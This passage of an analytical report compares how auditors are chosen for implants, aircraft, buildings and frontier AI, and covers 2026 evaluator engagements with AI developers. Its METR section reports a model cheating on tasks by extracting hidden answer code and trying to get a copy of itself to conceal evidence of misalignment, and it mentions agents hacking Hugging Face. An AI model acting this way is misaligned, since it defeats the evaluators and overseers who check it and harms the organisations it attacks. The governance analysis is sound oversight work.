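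PIP was TÜV Rheinland's client, and a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to make surprise visits that the rules don't require. But the case doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone and kept quiet. PIP's founder admitted that his staff hid the evidence before inspections, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013. A certifier assigned by lottery would probably have missed the fraud too if it had announced its visits and read the same documents.

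The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies, which audit manufacturers, to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. The manufacturer still chooses its notified body.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

PIP's certifier saw too little, but the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had enough access, because many of them were Boeing employees. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff do much of its certification work, partly because it lacks the engineers to do it all itself.

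Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had found the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and none of them reported it to the agency.

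Those employees had the skill and access to find the problem, but they were not independent, since Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". Until 2009 the FAA appointed the individuals who acted for it, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Afterwards an office inside Boeing chose and managed them.

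The FAA also erred by agreeing to delegate most of the work, and its engineers did not always know what they were approving. In its early safety analysis, Boeing said that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version that went into service could move it by 2.5 degrees. Even an FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing would have misjudged the risk by relying on the earlier figure.

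In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve or reject each employee a manufacturer picks for this role. Boeing still pays the employees it picks, so the reform is the kind of veto over selection discussed above for AI evaluators.

### Building control before Grenfell

From the mid-1980s, a developer in England could choose whether the local council or a private "approved inspector" checked a building against the safety rules. Both charged fees, so councils had to compete for work. On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up combustible cladding added during a recent refurbishment and killed 72 people.

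The council that owned Grenfell Tower also inspected its refurbishment before the fire, through its own building control department. The public inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that the department had not properly scrutinised the design or materials, and that the surveyor responsible had too much work and too little training. The main problem was competence and capacity rather than the choice of inspector, although the department was part of a public body with its own interest in the building.

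The best evidence against letting developers choose their inspectors comes from buildings other than Grenfell Tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall blocks. It concluded that a system in which commercial interests conflict with regulation could not serve the public well. An earlier government review by the engineer Judith Hackitt had recommended that those responsible for high-rise buildings no longer be able to choose their regulator.

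Removing builders' choice of inspector could not have solved everything. Apps (2025), in *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval*, points out that some builders had followed inadequate official guidance and used products they believed safe because of manufacturers' misleading claims. An independent inspector who relied on the same guidance and claims could have passed the same walls.

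### What happened after England removed the choice

In October 2023 the new Building Safety Regulator took over building control for higher-risk buildings, broadly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Developers of these buildings can no longer pick their inspector. They must pass three checks, called gateways, at the planning stage, before construction starts, and before anyone moves in. The regulator should decide on gateway 2 within 12 weeks for a new building and on gateway 3 within eight weeks. Work cannot go ahead without its approval.

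The Building Safety Regulator had delays almost from the start. At a conference covered in Inside Housing's *Capacity must increase at Building Safety Regulator as delays ‘causing real problems’*, one consultant said his fastest time through gateway 2 was 30 weeks. He said 464 inspectors were qualified to sign off these buildings and thought the regulator had half the capacity it needed. Another speaker had waited 13 weeks for confirmation that his application had arrived.

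The Building Safety Regulator blamed many of the delays on applicants. Its deputy director, Tim Galloway, defended it in Inside Housing's *BSR is ‘preventing unsafe homes from being built’, deputy director says*, when it was approving only 31% of gateway 2 applications. It had rejected plans that didn't show the foundations could support the building, and one whose own analysis showed smoke being blown into the escape routes. These are serious faults, which the reform was meant to catch. We can't tell from the figures how many of the same plans a council or a private inspector would have stopped.

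Delay can also make people less safe. Apps reports that by early October 2025, 869 existing buildings and 159 new ones were waiting for a gateway 2 decision, and that 271 of the existing buildings needed work on their external cladding. One block had been empty since October 2023, when an assessment found serious fire defects, and one resident was still paying the mortgage on a flat he could not legally enter. The block's owner got permission to start repairs only in September 2025.

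Finished buildings also had to wait for approval. *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog* (Tuahene, 2026) cites the law firm Irwin Mitchell, which reported that 55 of the 158 gateway 3 applications made in 2025 had taken more than three months to decide. The longest wait was 550 days, and 5,594 completed homes stood empty.

The regulator then replaced its system of assessment teams, which had built up a large backlog, with an "innovation unit" for new buildings (Housing Today, 2026). Waiting times for gateway 2 have since fallen sharply. The figures below come from Sims's *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026) and the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

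| Type of application | Period | Median time | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | August 2025 | 43 weeks | 39% |
| New buildings | Update of August 2026 | 22 weeks | 91% |
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 95% |
| Repairs to make existing buildings safe | November 2025 | 44 weeks | 32% |
| Repairs to make existing buildings safe | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 32 weeks | 93% |
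| Internal refurbishments | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 30 weeks | 91% |

Even the fastest category takes eight weeks longer than the legal limit. At gateway 3, the median approval took 21 weeks in the latest period, against a limit of eight.

The rise in approval rates is harder to interpret than the fall in waiting times. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, and the regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster. It may also have become more lenient, since it has faced heavy criticism for holding up new homes. The earlier 31% rate counted applications the regulator had declared invalid, and the regulator hasn't made clear in its latest update whether the new gateway 2 rates do too. No new building that passed gateway 2 has yet reached the final check, so the regulator can't compare what it approved with what was built.

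The delays are not good evidence against public selection itself. At about the same time, England removed the developer's choice, introduced a compulsory stop before construction, demanded more documents and gave the work to a new body with too few inspectors. As in Gujarat, nobody can separate the effect of selection from the rest. A regulator that assigned private inspectors from a pool would also have ended the developer's choice, and it would not have had to do every assessment itself. But it would have drawn on the same limited supply of qualified people.

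Much of the queue consists of small jobs. Galloway said the regulator had underestimated its workload mostly because it received more applications than expected for minor works that don't affect a building's structure or safety. In the latest period, internal refurbishments made up 54% of gateway 2 decisions. A law that required a public body to approve every update of an AI model could create the same kind of queue.

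## What laws on AI audits say about choice and access

Most laws that require audits of AI or online platforms let the audited company pick its auditor. A few, all European, also let a public body choose, but mainly for investigations.

Illinois went further than any other US state in July 2026, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act requires "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

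Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will designate independent verification organizations. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a registry of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law must join it.

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as facial recognition, and for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice supplements the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the media regulator, Ofcom, order a report on an online service from a "skilled person". New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring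 software since July 2023.

| Law | Who appoints | Who pays | Independence | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; fee can't depend on the result | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Developer; redacted copy to the state and the public |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Developer | Developer, at market rates | No dependence on the developer; fee can't depend on the result | Not specified | Not specified |
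| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Audited company | Audited company | No relationship likely to impair judgment; no auditing of one's own work | Not specified, but the report must list gaps in access | Audited company |
| EU AI Act, some high-risk systems | Developer, from approved bodies | Developer | No stake in the product and no consulting on it | Documents and data sets; the model itself as a last resort | Developer; authorities learn of refusals |
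| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Commission | Experts independent of AI developers | The model and its source code | Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | "Independent external" evaluators | Adequate access, information and time | European AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | No related services for a year before and after; ten-year limit | Relevant data and premises | Regulators in full; public with deletions |
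| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom appoints or approves | Company | Not defined | Whatever help the reviewer reasonably needs | Ofcom |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | Employer or software vendor | No part in making, selling or using the tool; no financial interest | Data on past candidates | Public, in summary |

### Who chooses

Illinois law requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor, so a developer makes a new choice each year. It can drop a strict auditor without asking the state or giving a reason. Readers could notice the change, because the developer must publish a redacted report every year. The law prevents the crudest kind of pressure by banning payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still fear losing next year's contract. In the incentive model above, the law does not reduce *q*, the chance that a harsh report loses the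 client.

The Illinois law also does little to penalize auditors who write lenient reports. A column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that the state has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors, and that its competence standard is only a couple of sentences long. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written such standards for frontier AI. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

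Some supporters of the Illinois bill wanted more separation between auditors and the companies they audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) endorsed the bill, but its director, Miles Brundage, who also led the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper, has suggested going further. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, he presented a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" as one option alongside pooled funding. He was more confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into reliance on the audited companies' money.

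Under the EU AI Act, a developer that needs a notified body may choose any body authorised for that kind of system, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system. In that case, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The Act makes opinion shopping somewhat harder, because the developer must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and the bodies must tell each other when they refuse or withdraw approval of a developer's quality system.

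Many high-risk systems need no outside check. A developer of hiring or credit-scoring software assesses its own compliance, and even a maker of biometric systems can do so if it follows the official technical standards in full. Outside checks by notified bodies matter more for products that already needed them, such as medical devices.

The European Commission has a stronger power over general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including source code. It can use this power to judge compliance when the developer hasn't supplied enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. So a developer can't count on choosing who examines a model that raises concerns, but most models may never be examined this way.

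Ofcom's power works in much the same way. If it suspects that a service is failing in its duties, or wants to understand the risk of failure, it can appoint a skilled person or make the company hire one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. Parliament had already given financial regulators nearly the same power over banks. But the Online Safety Act covers social media and search services, so it applies to AI developers only where their products provide those services.

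EU law also allows some scrutiny by people the company did not choose. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes "vetted researchers", who can study the risks of large platforms under the DSA. The researchers propose a project, and a regulator asks the platform for the data. The platform must provide the data or offer an effective alternative. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can appoint outside auditors when it inspects the most powerful platforms.

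### What counts as independent

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which combines an evaluation contract with a large commercial partnership, is a useful test of the legal definitions. Illinois prohibits an audit if either party "has a financial interest in the other party", but the law doesn't define "financial interest". If a court took it to mean only shares or loans, a consultancy could sell a developer many millions of dollars of other services and still audit it.

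AB 1405 bars an auditor from the job if any tie to the company, including a business one, is likely to compromise the auditor's judgment. A billion-dollar partnership would be hard to defend under that wording. The bill expressly exempts only the audit fee, provided it is reasonable. The DSA rule is narrower but easier to apply. In the 12 months before or after the audit, an auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits, though unrelated consulting is allowed.

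Californian legislators weakened the rule on job offers as the bill progressed. An earlier version, reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so the auditor could start work the following week. It still prevents an auditing firm from assigning someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer within the past 12 months.

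AB 1405 lets licensed accountants and their firms satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and if one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This probably gives accounting firms an advantage in the new market, although their standards don't cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

California registers auditors without licensing them. An auditor provides its name, a description of up to 500 words, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law requires audit teams to be competent, but nobody tests them before they start. The state relies on complaints, including from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. It can remove an auditor from the registry, but only after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

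SB 813 requires more of auditors who volunteer for designation. They must show the agency their qualifications, benchmarks and methods, and the agency must work out how to suspend those who misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or have cybersecurity lapses. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies will therefore help write the criteria for their own auditors, which may be unavoidable because few others have the knowledge.

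Developers have a fairly weak incentive to use these verifiers, because under SB 813 a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but not as conclusive. Supporters of private verification had hoped for more protection for developers. But the rule also makes a certificate from a lenient verifier less useful, because a victim's lawyers can attack the audit in court.

### What auditors may see, and who reads the result

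Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid them to take copies. What is "necessary" depends on the audit's purpose, which is mainly to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety framework. The developer decides in that framework which abilities would make a model dangerous, so a company that sets undemanding thresholds could pass every year.

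The rules that the auditor checks include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could justify deeper access. If a developer says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the test results, and perhaps to run some tests. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An auditor could therefore decide that it only needs to check whether the developer had sensible grounds, and a review of documents might be enough for that.

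The developer also controls what outsiders learn from the report. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy. The audit section gives them no clear right to the unredacted report, though the Illinois General Assembly must have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because it exempted unredacted reports they hold from freedom of information requests.

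Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential material from the public version of its audit report, but it must send the complete report to the regulators and explain the deletions. If the audit isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

In California, the public and the state may learn very little about an individual audit. Designated verifiers must report once a year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings. Under AB 1405, the auditor reports to the audited company and must list "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". This rule is valuable because an auditor who saw little evidence must disclose that even in a clean report. But only the audited company, which may have withheld the evidence, is sure to read the list.

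The EU AI Act is the most specific about access. A notified body that reviews a high-risk system may get full access to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as its task requires. If all other reasonable means fail, it can make a reasoned request for the model, including the relevant parameters. No US law in the table explicitly gives an auditor a comparable right to training data.

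Sources seem to disagree about whether EU rules require outside evaluators for general-purpose models. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends them but doesn't require them, whereas AVERI, as cited by MINT Lab, notes that the Code of Practice obliges signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Both descriptions can be right, because signing the Code is voluntary. Even a signatory can go without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

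### Pledges and proposals

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. The accord's promise of outside checks is voluntary, so a signatory that chose a friendly evaluator, or showed it very little, would face no legal penalty. In a letter that month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for much firmer terms. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want each company to admit several groups of evaluators, with full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. Nearly 30 countries have also supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

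The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, supports it, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. Developers could use the act to satisfy the Illinois law only if the act required independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

California may move sooner. In September Governor Newsom ordered four experts to advise on, among other things, whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. He released their report on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, reprinted by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement doesn't mention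 embedding, though an evaluator could hardly test a model throughout its training without working closely with the developer.

The proposal that matters more for who chooses auditors appears in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The group wants California to license auditors, be able to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. The article quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. Unlike Bauer-Kahan's account, this came directly from an evaluator.

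Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, had earlier proposed regulatory markets in which companies choose among licensed private regulators. It is therefore notable that the group would consider taking that choice away, though "consider" is a cautious word and the four may have compromised.

The group seems to expect companies to keep paying the auditors, because it proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which would discourage voluntary audits but matter little if audits are compulsory.

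None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also wants Congress to treat the plan as a minimum. He has a mixed record on AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), and is a likely presidential candidate, so some of the plan's ambition may be meant for a national audience.

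### What happened in New York City

New York City's law on hiring software is the oldest of these audit requirements. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had the tool independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software passes 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. The employer has to publish the figures and tell candidates about the tool, but it doesn't have to achieve any particular ratio.

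In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this definition. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

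The city's enforcement was also weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. As in Gujarat, a second inspection of the same subjects produced very different results, though here the weak first inspector was a public body.

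For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Too few audits appeared under New York City's law to show much about who should choose auditors, but the city's experience does show the importance of a clear scope. Illinois has done better by basing its scope on revenue and computing power, which are much easier to verify than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score, the test New York City used. From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, so Illinois officials will have a list of the companies that owe an audit, which New York City lacked.

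### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Commission designates the platforms that need audits under the DSA, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply to it. The first reports came out in late 2024, and the dispute since then has been about their quality.

Before those reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues warned that the big accounting and consulting firms would dominate the work and turn it into a standardised exercise. They also expected tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors to weaken the more ambitious methods that academics had developed.

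*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), by Solarova and colleagues, examined a selection of audit reports on three duties, which concern the profiling of minors, the transparency of recommendation systems and advertising based on sensitive data. It found that auditors used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth when they assessed AI-based systems. It recommends algorithmic auditing, in which researchers test a system's behaviour directly, for example with automated accounts that imitate users.

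Platforms choose and pay these auditors, so the work may have been shallow because the auditors wanted to please their clients. But the auditors were also new to the task, and the law prescribes few methods, so inexperience might have produced the same reports. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these audits with audits of the same platforms by people the Commission had appointed. The Commission could arrange this without a new law, because it can already appoint outside experts and auditors when it investigates a platform.

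## What happened when AI developers chose their own evaluators

While legislators debated who should appoint auditors, AI developers invited evaluators in and negotiated the terms with them. The developer chose the evaluator in every case, so the 2026 engagements differ mainly in how the other four powers were used: paying, setting the scope, granting access and deciding what the public gets to read.

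Payment has mattered less in AI evaluation than in accounting. Like METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, which studies how models behave, accepted no fee for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Accenture, however, is paid.

### Approval rights and silent exits

In June 2026 METR evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Both sides understood informally that the reviewers would look only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

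OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and it approved a fairly unflattering one. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and it trusted neither figure. It also wrote that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR did not conclude that the model was too dangerous to release, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done with that finding.

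A month earlier, METR had worked under less restrictive terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

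A company could also leave the exercise without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, the public would have read about the other four and never known that those two had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting detail was removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It explained that its work relies on strong working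 relationships with the companies.

The evaluator's own account describes the effect that the incentive model above predicts, even though no fee was involved. The case is mild, because a careful editor would cut an indefensible claim anyway and METR stands by its conclusions. The missing comparisons seem more serious, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company monitors its AI systems worst, and that company benefits if they don't find out. An evaluator that didn't need the companies' goodwill would have had less reason to hold back.

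### A critical review by an invited evaluator

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is evidence in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It let METR review the argument and shared non-public material with it. In May METR published its conclusion that the argument was not adequately supported.

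METR found that Anthropic's staff survey about the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it fully automated research, a possibility that Anthropic's argument overlooked. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

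Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR wrote two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision. It published both and recommended that readers use the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its text after seeing the criticism, and the public would have seen only the milder verdict.

Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator. METR had written a harsh report and kept the client, which is some evidence that *q* in the incentive model can be low even when the developer decides on renewal. Supporters of developer choice can fairly cite this, but it is only one case, and the criticism had little consequence for Anthropic because METR agreed that the risk was very low. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of the relationship.

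### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) hacked Hugging Face, a software company. The agents were powered by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack.

OpenAI first offered two days on site. The investigation grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR had reported no such change to its GPT-5.6 Sol post. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

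Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out another weakness. The three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More visits or more investigators would have helped.

METR and Redwood also admitted that their drafting was influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That worry is reasonable when developers can refuse, but a public investigator with a legal right to enter would not need to consider it.

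### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position in some talks appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

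The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Having a colleague listen while employees talk to an evaluator would make the employees say less. Banning evaluators from working for two developers would quickly use up the few evaluators available, since each could work for only one developer. Apparently no such ban applies to whole organisations, because METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November.

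Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but did not deny it outright. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

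A rule that protects only trade secrets can still prevent an evaluator from explaining a risk, because the explanation may itself be a trade secret. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train models, and an evaluator discovers that the method teaches them to hide their mistakes. The evaluator can't explain the danger without describing the method. Reuters was told that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

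More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the September letter, which asked for protection from retaliation as well as the editorial control and access described above. On 14 October, according to Reuters, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators should be able to disclose redactions and limits on access. Developers could still choose their own evaluators under all of these conditions.

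The demand for timely publication conflicts with one of OpenAI's principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This is sensible for flaws that attackers could exploit, and it is normal practice in computer security. It is harder to defend when an evaluator finds that a company broke its own safety rules, because a delay of a few weeks could mean the model is released before the finding is published.

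### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic settled part of the dispute on 15 October by announcing three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the highest tier, which so far contains only METR, have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

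Six METR researchers can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic requires a redaction, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

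These are the strongest publication rights in any of the 2026 engagements, and they address some of the complaints about METR's earlier work. Readers of the next METR report on Anthropic should be able to see where Anthropic intervened. But the team's six people can't read everything. Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that a team with employee-level access also gets an employee-level volume of documents, and will spend most of its time keeping up. He wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

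The lower tiers raise a different problem, because Anthropic decides who moves up. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even if nobody intends this. It is reasonable for Anthropic to start cautiously with an organisation it hardly knows. METR's promotion after a critical review should reassure the others a little, but published criteria for promotion would reassure them more.

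Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but at the time of Reuters' report the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, so it has an interest in how well developers control their agents. It also has business interests in AI.

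### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside evaluators.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report and adds OpenAI's claims that the misconduct went further and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The company has also cited a "significant breach of trust".

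The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

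Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can't let employees break its confidentiality rules just because they are sharing information with an evaluator. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an investigation it had invited.

Under either account, the dismissals left unclear what staff may tell an evaluator, which gives an OpenAI employee who knows something awkward a reason to keep quiet. Wang made this point publicly, and all three raised it in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They also urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

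Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced "embedded assessments" by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation has its own terms.

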